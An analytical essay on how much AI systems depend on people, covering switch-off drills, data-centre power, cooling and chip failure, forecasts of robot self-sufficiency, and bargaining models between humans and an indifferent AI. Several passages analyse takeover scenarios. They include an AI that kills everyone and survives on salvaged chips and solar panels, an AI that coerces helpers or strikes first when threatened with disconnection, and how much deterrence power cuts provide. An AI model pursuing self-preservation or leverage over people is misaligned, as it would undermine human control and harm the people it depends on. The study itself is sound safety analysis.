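In a switch-off drill, an organisation turns off its AI for part of its work and records what staff complete without it. This can reveal shortfalls that don't appear in a written plan, which tends to describe what ought to happen. For example, an insurer's exit plan might rely on 40 former claims handlers who can each process 20 claims a day, or 800 in total. In the drill, the insurer finds that 12 of them have left or are on leave, and another 8 no longer have access to the old claims software. The remaining 20 process 15 claims a day each,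 for a total of 300, which is less than 40 percent of what the insurer had planned for.

A drill can also reveal AI that the inventory missed, such as an overnight job that nobody remembered or a supplier whose own service depends on the same model. The Pentagon's contractors had to find such dependencies under a deadline. If the insurer repeats the drill after a month, it can see how quickly its handlers improve with practice, which the studies of lost skill did not establish.

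The length of a drill matters, like the length of an outage, because staff who know the AI will return tomorrow put off difficult claims and catch up later. A one-day drill therefore makes the fallback look better than it is, and a week-long drill gives a more accurate result. Where a mistake could injure someone, as in a hospital, staff can do the task by hand while the AI keeps running in the background and a colleague compares the results.

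A firm cannot rehearse a society-wide loss of AI on its own. During its drill, its suppliers still have their AI, and temporary workers are easy to find because no other firm needs them. Ten insurers could each pass a drill by calling in 50 people from the same agency, which may have only 80. A regulator could detect this shortage by comparing the firms' plans, or by having several firms switch off their AI in the same week.

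The same problem can arise when one AI replaces another, because both may depend on the same infrastructure. Suppose a bank's main model and its backup are each unavailable 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each model's downtime comes from faults in a shared cloud, both are down for about 0.5 percent of the time, or 44 hours a year. Providers with separate contracts and brands can still fail together, as may have happened to Claude and Grok in September 2026.

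The quickest backup to install is often the one most likely to run in the same cloud as the system it replaces. According to Defense One, Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks first partly because it was the easiest model to run on Amazon's cloud, which the department already used. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud. A model on another cloud would have taken longer to set up but would have kept working if Amazon's failed. Human fallbacks can also depend on the cloud if customer files or staff logins are stored there. A drill that turns off only the model won't reveal these dependencies, so the bank has to block everything that runs in the same cloud and check whether its staff can still open a customer's file.

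## Estimating what AI systems lose without power, chips and maintenance

The data centres that run a bank's AI depend on people to run power plants, deliver fuel, repair pumps and make chips. If any of this work stopped, the loss to AI systems would depend on which supply ended. A data centre that lost its electricity would stop within days at most, while one that lost only its chip deliveries could run for years.

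### What an AI system can lose

A disconnection can end running copies, slow them down, prevent more from starting or destroy the stored weights. A power failure ends running copies but leaves the stored weights intact. Copies on an overheating chip keep running, but more slowly. When chip deliveries end, existing copies keep running at full speed, but operators can add few new ones.

When a system was expected to grow, the size of its loss depends on the baseline. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and plans to have 200,000 in a year. Deliveries stop, and 9 percent of the existing chips fail. The operator ends the year with 91,000 chips, which is 9 percent fewer than it started with but 54.5 percent fewer than it had planned. The losses below are relative to the starting level, so they leave out the growth that AI systems would have had.

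Losing the weights would do the most lasting damage, because the operator would have to train the model again. It is also the least likely loss, since weights are easy to copy to several sites. If they survive, restarting can be quick. When a chip fails during a large training run at Meta, the whole run usually restarts from its last saved state, which takes up to 10 minutes on about 100,000 AI chips (GPUs) (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). After a long disconnection, most of the delay would come from restoring power and hardware.

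A halted model can't restart itself. Restarting it takes someone who controls the hardware and can read the model's weights. A company that rents its computing capacity could keep its weights but have nowhere to run them, and a government that seized a data centre could run only the models whose weights it could read.

### Power and cooling

The table lists the inputs in the order in which their loss would reduce computing.

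| Input that ends | When computing falls |
|---|---|
| Grid power, at a site without backup | Almost at once |
| Cooling | After seconds or minutes |
| Backup fuel, once the grid has failed | Usually after 12 to 72 hours |
| Repair staff | By perhaps a few percent a month |
| Spare parts | When the stock on site runs out |
| New chips | By a few percent a year |

Most data centres have batteries that power the computers when the grid fails, until diesel generators take over. Older designs allowed 15 to 30 minutes for this, according to jasonagee in *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center*, but a generator normally starts much faster. *Diesel Generators*, a textbook chapter, gives a starting time of 10 to 20 seconds and reports that about 1 percent of well-maintained generators fail to start, compared with more than 5 percent of neglected ones.

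The site can then run until its fuel is gone. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel, as Mission Critical reported, and commercial operators often store enough for 72 hours or more. Tankers could bring more, but a large AI site would need many. The computers at Microsoft's new site near Atlanta draw 321 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Generators burn 250 to 300 litres per megawatt-hour, so running those computers for 72 hours would take around 6 million litres, or about 200 tankers carrying 30,000 litres each, not counting the fuel needed for cooling.

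Microsoft chose not to install on-site generators or backup batteries for its GPUs in Atlanta because, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025), the grid there is reliable enough without them. The company expects power to be available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of failure a year. Going without backup is a sensible way to save money if accidents are the only danger, but it leaves the GPUs with almost no protection if a utility or government cuts their power on purpose. All of them would then stop working within moments.

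A site running on generators would still need people even if fuel deliveries were steady. Each generator needs about a week of maintenance a year if it runs continuously. In the textbook's example, a 100-megawatt data centre runs on 50 generators, each of which fails on average once every 10,000 hours, so mechanics would have to deal with a failure about every 200 hours, or about 44 a year. Events elsewhere can also make fuel more expensive. *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (Uptime Institute, April 2026) reported that war in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40 percent in the United States and up to 80 percent in other places.

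Cooling can fail even while the computers still have power. In *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off the pumps that sent coolant to a rack of servers and timed how long it took before the processors slowed themselves down to avoid damage. With coolant at 45°C, this happened after 23 seconds at full load, 56 seconds at a quarter load and about five minutes when idle. Coolant at 20°C extended the time at full load to only 34 seconds.

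The experiment dates from 2017 and used ordinary processors, but newer evidence also points to very short times. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes simulations of a liquid-cooled site that lost mains power. Without battery-backed cooling or a reserve of cold water, temperatures passed the industry's limits within seconds. A large enough tank of chilled water kept temperatures acceptable until the chillers restarted, but if they never restart, the tank only delays the shutdown.

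Losing the water supply is a smaller problem at sites like Atlanta, which reuses the same coolant in a closed loop. Microsoft designed the first filling to last at least six years, so a cut in the supply might go unnoticed for a long time. A broken pump, however, could slow the computers within a minute.

### Repairs, parts and new chips

The best-known failure figures for AI hardware, which Meta published in 2024, come from training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Lockwood's notes on hardware reliability list 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory over 54 days. TrendForce cites a calculation, based on these figures, of an annual failure rate of about 9 percent.

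Salpekar and colleagues provide newer data from Meta. A training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and faults in GPUs or their memory caused 32 percent of them. If each server held eight GPUs, such faults affected about 3 percent of GPUs a year, a much lower rate than Llama 3's. On 100,000 GPUs, Meta had a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as many per GPU as in the smaller job. If GPUs and their memory caused the same share of those failures, the annual rate was about 9 percent, similar to Llama 3's.

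Both rates count interruptions, some of which engineers can fix by restarting a server or replacing a part other than the GPU, so 9 percent is probably too high for permanent GPU losses. But a working GPU is no use if its server has failed.

Many faults can be fixed without physical work. In a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, 46 percent of maintenance tickets concerned software, 41 percent hardware and 13 percent the building or its environment, according to *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026). AI agents could fix many of the software faults, and Meta's systems already remove some broken servers from a job automatically. Diagnosis can be slow, however. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days.

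Hardware faults would accumulate if the repair staff left. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates between 2 and 5 percent a month, and many of those failures required repair by the manufacturer. Spare capacity can make up for the loss for a while. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projected that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent more capacity than they use to cope with GPU failures. A site with 10 percent spare capacity that lost 3 percent of its hardware a month could still deliver its full output for about three months.

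A site built to run without staff could do much better. In 2018 Microsoft put a sealed data centre on the seabed, and after two years its servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. The researchers suspected this was because the nitrogen inside was less corrosive than air and nobody was there to bump the equipment. Microsoft thought such sites could run unattended for up to 10 years. Today's AI racks use far more power than that equipment did, so the result is better evidence of what designers could achieve than of what would happen in an existing AI data centre.

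How long spare parts would last depends on whether a site has stocked the right ones. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, GPU memory caused 23 percent of interruptions, more than any other cause. On the university supercomputer that Cui studied, GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU. An operator who stocked parts based on one system's failures could run out of the part that fails most often on another. Larger equipment takes a long time to replace even when its manufacturers are still operating. *Diesel Generators* gives 8 to 28 weeks for a large generator, and up to 36 when demand is high.

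New chips are the input whose loss takes longest to matter. A popular claim holds that AI chips last three years at most. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced it to an anonymous source in what looked like a paid interview, and collected evidence for longer lives:

- More than 95 percent of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of the Titan supercomputer survived three years.
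- Google has said that it still runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load.
- The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

The two company statements don't include how many chips failed, and Titan's GPUs drew less power than current ones. Still, owners often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. They would lose that reason if newer chips stopped arriving, so normal replacement dates understate how long the hardware could last after a disconnection.

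### An example with failing chips

Suppose that 9 percent of an AI system's chips fail each year, that nobody replaces them, and that power and cooling continue. The share still working after *t* years is

remaining share = (1 − 0.09)^*t*

which gives 91 percent after one year and 62 percent after five. The table compares this with other failure rates.

| Chips that fail | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
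|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| 9% a year | 91% | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| 2% a month | 78% | 48% | 30% | 9% |

The last row applies the lower end of IBM's range to chips, as if every hardware fault permanently disabled a chip. All three rows use a constant failure rate. Old chips may fail faster, which would make the right-hand columns too optimistic.

A power cut at a site with 72 hours of fuel eliminates 99 percent of the site's computing over the first year. Ending chip deliveries reduces computing by an average of less than 5 percent over the same year, because most of the chips that fail do some work first. Baldwin's requirement to state what a party depends on matters here because "AI depends on people" could refer to either loss.

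How chips are grouped into servers also matters. If a server holds eight chips and becomes useless when one fails, the 9 percent annual failure rate leaves only 47 percent of servers working after a year (0.91 to the eighth power) and about 2 percent after five years. Technicians could avoid most of this loss by moving working chips out of broken servers, and so could software that lets a model run on seven chips instead of eight. Losing both repair staff and chip deliveries could therefore do far more damage than losing the deliveries alone.

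Hardware failures disrupt training more than everyday use. A copy that answers questions on one server keeps working when another server fails, but an ordinary training run needs all its chips at once. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, Meta's job on 100,000 GPUs would have spent only 44 percent of its time training. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80 percent by dividing the chips into groups, so the others keep working while one recovers. Without such methods, a disconnection could prevent AI companies from training large new models long before most running copies stopped.

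Better software could also offset some of the lost hardware. If programmers or AI models halved the computing each copy needs, the 62 percent of chips left after five years could run about 25 percent more copies than the full set did at the start. These savings would not help a site without power.

### Whether AI could replace its human suppliers

Those figures describe sensitivity, the loss when nothing replaces the missing inputs. The vulnerability of AI systems depends on what could replace those inputs. For now, companies would do most of this work, and it would take them a long time. A data centre that permanently lost its grid connection could build its own diesel plant, but people would still have to supply the fuel, and according to *Diesel Generators*, a large plant designed to run more or less continuously takes three to six years from plan to operation.

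Robots could eventually do the work inside the data centre. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) models a data centre in space that robots maintain. Each megawatt of computing needs about 70 unplanned repairs and more than 300 planned replacements a year. This work takes 560 to 700 robot-hours, so a site the size of Microsoft's in Atlanta would keep only 21 to 26 robots busy around the clock. In the model, rockets also deliver about 6.6 tonnes of parts and supplies per megawatt each year, or some 2,100 tonnes for a site of that size. The figures rest on assumptions about hardware that engineers would have to design for robots, and conditions in orbit differ from those on the ground. Even so, they suggest that making and delivering the parts would be a much bigger job than fitting them.

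In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots that could repair power plants, mine quartz, make chips from it and put up buildings to house the chips. Those robots would also have to be in wide use, so an AI that knew how to run a power plant would not qualify if people still ran all the power plants.

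Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance of existing within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never exist.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra believes the main reason humanoid robots are not yet useful is that their control software is not good enough, and AI software is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot may run down its battery in an hour or two and need repairs after a few days. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or more cheap,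 reliable robots. Six years earlier, he had thought simple delivery robots were about to appear everywhere, but they still had not.

Lee's concern about repairs is serious if robots break every few days, but much less so if they wear out after a year or two. Cotra asked Lee to imagine that production doubled every year once the robots were good enough. Starting from 10,000 a year, factories would have made more than a million robots after 7 years and 10 million after 10. If each robot lasted only a year, building a fleet of the same size would take about one year longer, because half of all the robots ever made would be less than a year old. If each lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, the delay would be more than six years.

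Cotra and Lee also said what evidence would change their forecasts. Cotra pointed to an advance in general-purpose robotics at Google DeepMind, whose videos showed robots coping with slight changes in their surroundings. She expected the technology to improve meaningfully in the next couple of years. If it didn't improve at all, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their number would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

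Better software would not settle Lee's doubts about robots' bodies, because it doesn't make a motor last longer. Even a very capable robot may need people nearby. If it handles 1,000 parts in a shift with 99 percent success, it still fails ten times, and someone has to deal with the failures. Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 percent of a job and employers to keep people for the rest, because that is cheaper than perfecting the machine.

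Cotra and Lee also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee asked how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if all their employees vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it could take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replied that AI companies will train models on that kind of work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable models will be able to learn unfamiliar tasks by experimenting, even if they do them badly at first.

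It is unclear how profitable it would be. Cotra pointed out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can't make AI chips fast enough, so anything that helps build factories faster would be valuable. Lee agreed, but doubted that automating routine work would help much, because he suspected that factories had already automated most of it and were short of experts. If he is right, AI systems would most need the experts' knowledge, which is the hardest to collect as training data.

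### How many people AI still needs

Full self-sufficiency is a demanding standard, and AI systems could become much less dependent without reaching it. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed, though neither had counted them. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain, from mines to data centres, and record which tasks people do and which machines do.

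Cotra and Lee disagreed about how far the number of people needed could fall before it reached zero. Cotra imagined millions of robots helped by only a few thousand people, who might wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Lee accepted that AI could direct people this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thought a few thousand would be far too few because the remaining tasks are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of its work, that person has to be in Chile, and someone else has to be near each telephone pole and in each crawl space where a cable needs replacing.

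The number of workers AI needs matters because people can refuse to work. An AI could hardly bribe or threaten tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries, but Cotra noted that it might find a few hundred willing helpers, or coerce them. Needing a thousand people instead of ten million would therefore greatly change AI's position, even though it would not be self-sufficient in either case by Cotra's definition. Mohseni's bargaining model can represent such intermediate cases because it includes AI's independence as a variable.

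### Chips and solar panels left behind

AI Impacts, a research group, argued that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself. The power grid would fail without its workers. The group estimates that GPUs last about 5 to 7 years, and the engineers who know how to make more would be dead. The AI might believe it could rebuild the whole supply chain, but it couldn't be sure without trying first, and people would probably notice if it practised making chips or running its own grid.

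The group thought it possible for the AI to persuade or enslave the people it needed instead, but difficult because there are so many of them in so many places. It also acknowledged that a capable AI has this reason to wait only if it has long-term goals. An AI that didn't care about its own survival might destroy its suppliers anyway, as some human murderers also kill themselves.

Critics reply that the AI would inherit everything people had made. In one scenario, a single AI as capable as a brilliant scientist runs on one chip, with one solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. Panels can work for 30 years, and chips may last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and clean. Robots can repair one another. The AI would have a long time to learn to make chips, and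 could use slower, simpler methods than today's factories because it wouldn't have to compete on price.

Defenders of the original argument answer that power would run out long before then. Estimates of how long the grid would last without people range from days to months, and neither side has offered good evidence for its figure. But an AI that already had its own solar panels could keep running after the grid failed, and at least one defender conceded that such an AI could rebuild slowly.

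The amount of power matters as much as its source. According to Epoch AI's figures, the Atlanta site uses about 860 watts for computing power equal to one H100, a common AI chip. A 400-watt solar panel produces perhaps 70 watts averaged over a year, so supplying this would take about twelve panels, plus batteries for the night. Running the whole site this way would take around 4.5 million panels, which the robots would have to find, move and connect while maintaining themselves.

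Salvage could plausibly keep a small number of copies running for years, which undermines the claim that AI could not survive without people, but it could not keep most of today's AI running. If 1 percent of copies survived the first month, the AI side would have lost 99 percent of its operation and could restore it only as fast as its robots could work. The remaining 1 percent might be enough for an AI whose only goal is to continue existing, but it would be close to a total loss for a company that sells AI services.

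The thought experiment also removes the people who would obstruct the AI in a real disconnection. If a government cuts off a data centre, its guards, engineers and police are still there, and so are the owners of the chips and solar panels that the robots would need to take. These people might keep the AI from getting any solar panels, even if it could run for decades on what it found in an empty world.

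## Comparing the two losses and what the difference gives

If a government cut the power to every data centre, AI systems would lose computing and nearly all their running copies, and any goals they had would go unmet. People would lose income and the services those copies provide, and some might die if a hospital couldn't cope. It is hard to say which loss is larger, because a life and an hour of computing have no common unit that would let anyone subtract one loss from the other.

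An analyst can avoid the exchange rate between the two losses by measuring each side against itself. The analyst can compare what share of its own output each side loses, how long each can hold out, or how well each would do without the other. These comparisons don't always give the same answer about which side loses more.

### Shares of each side's own output

The table compares the invented economy's loss from a year without AI with the AI side's loss, which depends on what people stop supplying. The AI figures are averages over the year for a data centre with 72 hours of backup fuel and a 9 percent annual chip failure rate.

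| What stops | Society's loss over a year | AI systems' loss over a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI services and data-centre power | 3.0% of output | about 99% of computing |
| AI services and chip deliveries | 3.0% of output | about 4.6% of computing |
| Chip deliveries only | under 0.5% of output | about 4.6% of computing |

The last row assumes that AI services shrink in step with computing and that nobody adjusts. The two losses look similar only in the middle row, which is also the least likely case. It assumes that people keep the data centres powered while someone withholds all AI services from them, though they would have little reason to.

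The percentages are also hard to compare directly, because society's 3.0 percent is a loss after adjustment, while the AI side's figures assume that nothing replaces the missing inputs. Society's figure also leaves out the cost of hiring and training. If society didn't adjust either, it would lose 10 percent, more than twice the AI side's 4.6 percent.

The percentage lost also depends on the denominator. The functions that normally use AI produce 7,300 of the economy's 36,500 units a year, so a loss of 1,085 units is 3.0 percent of the whole economy but 15 percent of those functions' output. Neither percentage measures how the loss is distributed. An economy could lose 3.0 percent because everyone is slightly poorer or because a few regions have no working hospitals. The losses also differ in whether they can be reversed, since a stopped model can run again but a recovery in output does not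 bring back any patients who died during the first month.

### How long each side can hold out

The outcome of a standoff depends on which side has to give in first. If AI services and grid power stop together, the bank that can tolerate two days without payments reaches its limit a day before a data centre with 72 hours of fuel shuts down. The AI side outlasts the bank even though it will lose 99 percent of its computing over the year. At a site without backup power, such as Microsoft's near Atlanta, the data centre would shut down before the bank reached its limit.

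This comparison is useful because it measures both sides in time, but it is hard to choose the point at which a side gives in. If only chip deliveries stop, an AI operator can hold out for more than seven years if it gives in after losing half its computing, but only about six and a half months if it gives in after losing 5 percent. Regulators require a stated limit for banks, but nobody has set one for AI systems. Their owners have debts to pay and might give in long before hardware losses force them to.

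### What each side would have without the other

A party's outside option is what it would have if it refused to deal with the other. In the invented economy, people would have 99 units a day once they had adjusted. At present, AI systems without any human-supplied inputs would have almost nothing after a few days. Each side can compare an offer with its own outside option without knowing how to value the other side's loss.

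In the bargaining solution that John Nash proposed in 1950, two parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. Suppose deal A gives people a gain of 2 and the AI a gain of 3, while deal B gives them 4 and 1. The products are 6 and 4, so Nash's solution is deal A. Measuring the AI's gains in units a tenth of the size changes the products to 60 and 40, so the solution is still A. A rule that maximised the smaller gain would switch from A to B when the units changed.

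Mohseni ran into this problem when solving a model of bargaining between people and AI under several rules for 512 combinations of assumptions. Trade with an AI that didn't care about people left both sides better off in 36 percent of cases under Nash's rule, 39 percent under a rule that compares each side's gain with the largest gain it could have had, and 59 percent under a rule that compares absolute gains. Mohseni attributes the 59 percent figure to the choice of units.

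The share of output is the easiest of these measures to explain when describing damage. Outside options are better for predicting a bargain because they are what each side would fall back on, but they aren't enough to determine how much the better-placed side can get.

### Whether losing less brings power

*Interdependence in World Politics* ranks sources of power by strength, from sensitivity through economic vulnerability to military force. In this ranking, stronger sources also cost more to use, so the strongest may not be worth its cost. Keohane and Nye expect parties to turn to stronger, costlier sources as the stakes rise, particularly when a party is weak by one measure and strong by another.

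Their example is an oil company whose contract lets it set output and prices. The company seems to have the upper hand until the host government realizes that it can withstand the consequences of changing the contract unilaterally. An AI company that threatened to withdraw its services could be in the same position. In the invented economy, even a general withdrawal would mean a loss of 10 units a day at first but only 1 unit a day after six months. The government could also send police to the data centre, and if it obtained readable weights and willing engineers, it could run the models itself.

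Exploiting a real vulnerability can backfire too. The United States imposed an economic embargo on Japan in 1940–41, and Japan responded by attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. If people threatened to cut off electricity to an AI that could do serious harm, its dependence on electricity would give it a reason to act first.

Keohane and Nye also point out that the more dependent party may be more willing to suffer, as North Vietnam was when the United States tried to coerce it. A smaller party may also be more united. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a milder example. The department could turn to other models and Anthropic stood to lose a $200 million contract, but the company still refused to allow the uses it objected to. The department could leave because it had alternatives, but it didn't get what it had asked for.

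According to Wagner's 1988 article, *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, the less dependent party can gain political influence only if trading economic benefits for political concessions leaves both parties better off than bargaining over the economic benefits alone.

In an invented example, a hospital depends heavily on an AI provider, which has already used this to charge a high price. The provider now wants access to patient records, which it values at €1 million a year. Handing them over would cost the hospital €3 million in lawsuits and lost trust. The hospital would want a price cut of at least €3 million, and the provider would offer at most €1 million, so they don't agree. If the records were worth €5 million to the provider, a price cut of €4 million would suit both. The hospital is equally dependent in both cases, but a deal is possible only in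 the second, because the records are then worth more to the provider than handing them over would cost the hospital.

The argument is convincing when the stronger party has already taken all it can in money, which may not be the case with AI. Many people use chatbots for free but would want money to give them up, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in a survey. A provider that charges far less than its service is worth has unused bargaining power, which it could use to ask for something other than money. But a rival that is nearly as good would limit what the provider could ask for, however valuable AI is as a whole.

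### A model of bargaining between people and AI

Mohseni's model, from November 2026, gives a condition under which trade can benefit both people and an AI that doesn't care about them. The two sides divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. The symbols are:

- *x*: the share of resources that people get. The AI gets 1 − *x*.
- *s*: how productive resources are in people's hands. It was 1 before AI, and AI raises it.
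- *h*: the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- *m*: the share that sustains the human labour, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on.
- *κ* (kappa): the AI's capability, meaning how much it achieves towards its own goals per unit of resources.
- *θ* (theta): the AI's independence, or the fraction of its productivity that it keeps if people get less than *m*.

People's payoff is 1 − e^(−*s* × *x*), where *x* is their share of the resources and *s* is how productive those resources are compared with before AI. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI, they reach that payoff again when *s* × *x* = 1, so the share they need is *h* = 1/*s*. If AI makes resources four times as productive for people, they need only a quarter of them to match their payoff before AI.

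The AI achieves *κ* × (1 − *x*) if people get at least *m*. With all the resources and no help from people, it would achieve *κ* × *θ*. It therefore gains from a deal only if 1 − *x* is larger than *θ*, which means that it will never give people more than 1 − *θ*. People gain only if they get more than *h*. Some division benefits both sides when

*θ* < 1 − (the larger of *m* and *h*)

When *s* = 4 and *m* is below a quarter, the limit is 0.75. The table assumes *m* is 5 percent and shows the best case for people.

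| AI independence, *θ* | Most the AI would give people | People's payoff at that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.33 |

The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition because what the AI gains from people's cooperation and what it could achieve alone grow in proportion as it becomes more capable. Capability matters only if it makes the AI more independent or strengthens its position in other ways. Today *θ* is close to 0 over any period longer than a few days.

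But being needed doesn't guarantee people a good deal. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, it would give people just enough to keep them working and stop them from rejecting the deal. Suppose people would lose half their pre-AI payoff if negotiations failed, perhaps because the AI outbid them for land and energy. They would accept about 9.5 percent of the resources and a payoff of 0.32, even if the AI couldn't produce anything without them.

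Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. The condition for mutual benefit held in 62 percent of them, but the agreement left both sides better off in only 37 percent. The AI's bargaining power accounted for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they suggest that dependence is much weaker protection than it sounds.

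### The costs people can impose

People can also have leverage over an AI that hardly needs them if they can damage it. Let *γ* (gamma) be what the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of the most it could achieve. The AI will then accept giving people any share below 1 − *θ* + *γ*. Without this threat, an AI with an independence of 0.9 would give up at most 10 percent of the resources. If *γ* is 0.2, it would give up as much as 30 percent, more than the 25 percent people need.

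This is closer to deterrence than to trade, because the AI accepts the deal only to avoid a fight. It would end up with 70 to 75 percent of what it could achieve with everything, but it could have had 90 percent if people had not existed. In Keohane and Nye's terms, people have moved from using economic vulnerability to using military force, which brings greater burdens.

The threat can also shrink without people losing any of their weapons. If people can destroy 20 units of output when the AI can produce 100, *γ* is 0.2. If the AI's potential output grows to 1,000 and people can still destroy only 20, *γ* falls to 0.02. At an independence of 0.9, the most the AI would give people then falls from 30 to 12 percent. A power switch that stops every data centre would keep *γ* high however much the AI produced, but only while every data centre remained connected to it.

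### How far to trust the 0.75

The limit of 0.75 follows from assuming that *s* is 4. Mohseni's own figures use 3, which lowers the limit to about 0.67. If resources became ten times as productive in people's hands, the limit would be 0.90, because people would need so little that even a fairly independent AI might find their help worth the resources they use. Beyond that, *m* becomes the constraint. An AI that must use 5 percent of resources to sustain its workers can't gain from employing them once its independence passes 0.95.

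The model also makes the AI's productivity drop all at once when people get less than *m*. Real dependence is more gradual. An AI that underpaid the people who maintain the grid might have a few more power failures each year, and it could accept them. The model leaves out this possibility, so it may overstate how safe people are just below the limit.

Treating people as a single party is a more serious simplification. If several groups can supply the same input, the AI can make them compete, and each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. Cotra and Lee thought that today's AI needs tens of millions of workers, but those workers have leverage only if they can refuse together. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of people control the chips and data centres. Even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, they stay better off than before AI until its independence passes 0.92.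 At an independence of 0.5, everyone else already relies on the AI to care about them a great deal. This gap at 0.5 disappears without Mohseni's assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict.

When several AIs compete for people's cooperation, they raise the offer towards 1 − *θ*, the full value of that cooperation. They won't offer more than that, so competition can't protect people whose help is worth nothing.

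Finally, an AI that wanted nothing people have could leave them alone, and they would keep what they had before AI even though trade had ended. Mohseni accepts this. The pessimistic result requires an AI that has a use for people's land, energy or materials.

### The case for trade

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are more hopeful about trade. As Mohseni describes their position, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) argues that AI systems should have the right to own property and make contracts. An AI that can keep what it earns has something to lose from a conflict, and repeated trade could benefit both sides. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which may not need anything from people. Mohseni replies that contracts hold only while trading is worth more to the AI than breaking them, and that the gains from trade vanish as the AI stops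 needing people. The two positions are compatible for AI that still depends on people, but they differ over how reassuring that period is.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) defends trade even with an AI far stronger than people. He starts with an AI that wants zinc owned by people it doesn't care about. If people can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't, they may be able to move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. If there is no rival, a patient AI will still leave people enough to keep producing, much as a dictator taxes a country instead of looting it.

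Suppose looting yields an AI 10 units this year and 1 in every later year, because people who have lost everything produce little. Taxation yields 4 units every year. The AI prefers taxation if it values a unit next year at least two-thirds as much as a unit this year. Thompson expects AI to be patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Designing AI to care only about the near future, which some researchers favour for safety, could therefore make a very powerful AI more destructive.

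Even an AI with only one chance to take something might have to pay for it. People could produce only what they needed to live on and make more only if the AI paid in advance, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. As in a disconnection, workers would have leverage because they could withhold their future output. This would require great discipline, because any group that produced a surplus before being paid would give the AI something to steal.

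Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is short-sighted. Thompson also assumes a fourth condition, that the AI always wants what people produce, and defends it with comparative advantage. An AI that could mine zinc better than people might still leave the job to them because its own computing had better uses. Mohseni answers that people's contribution must be worth more than the resources they need to live well. Thompson's standard is that people avoid catastrophe, while Mohseni's is that they are at least as well off as before AI. A heavily taxed population could therefore meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's.

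### Dependence without bargaining

AI systems might never bargain with anyone. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, instead ask which kinds of AI would spread if they depended on people for repairs. They divide AI into lineages, groups of copies that share weights and infrastructure, so all the copies in a lineage can fail at once. Each copy either spends some of its resources helping people or spends all of them making more copies. Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but it works like insurance if people are more likely to restore helpful systems after a failure.

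In this model, AI systems' dependence on people does not by itself favor helpful systems. If people are equally likely to restore every system, unhelpful copies get the same repairs without the effort of helping, and they take over. A larger or richer human population doesn't change this, because all lineages benefit from it equally.

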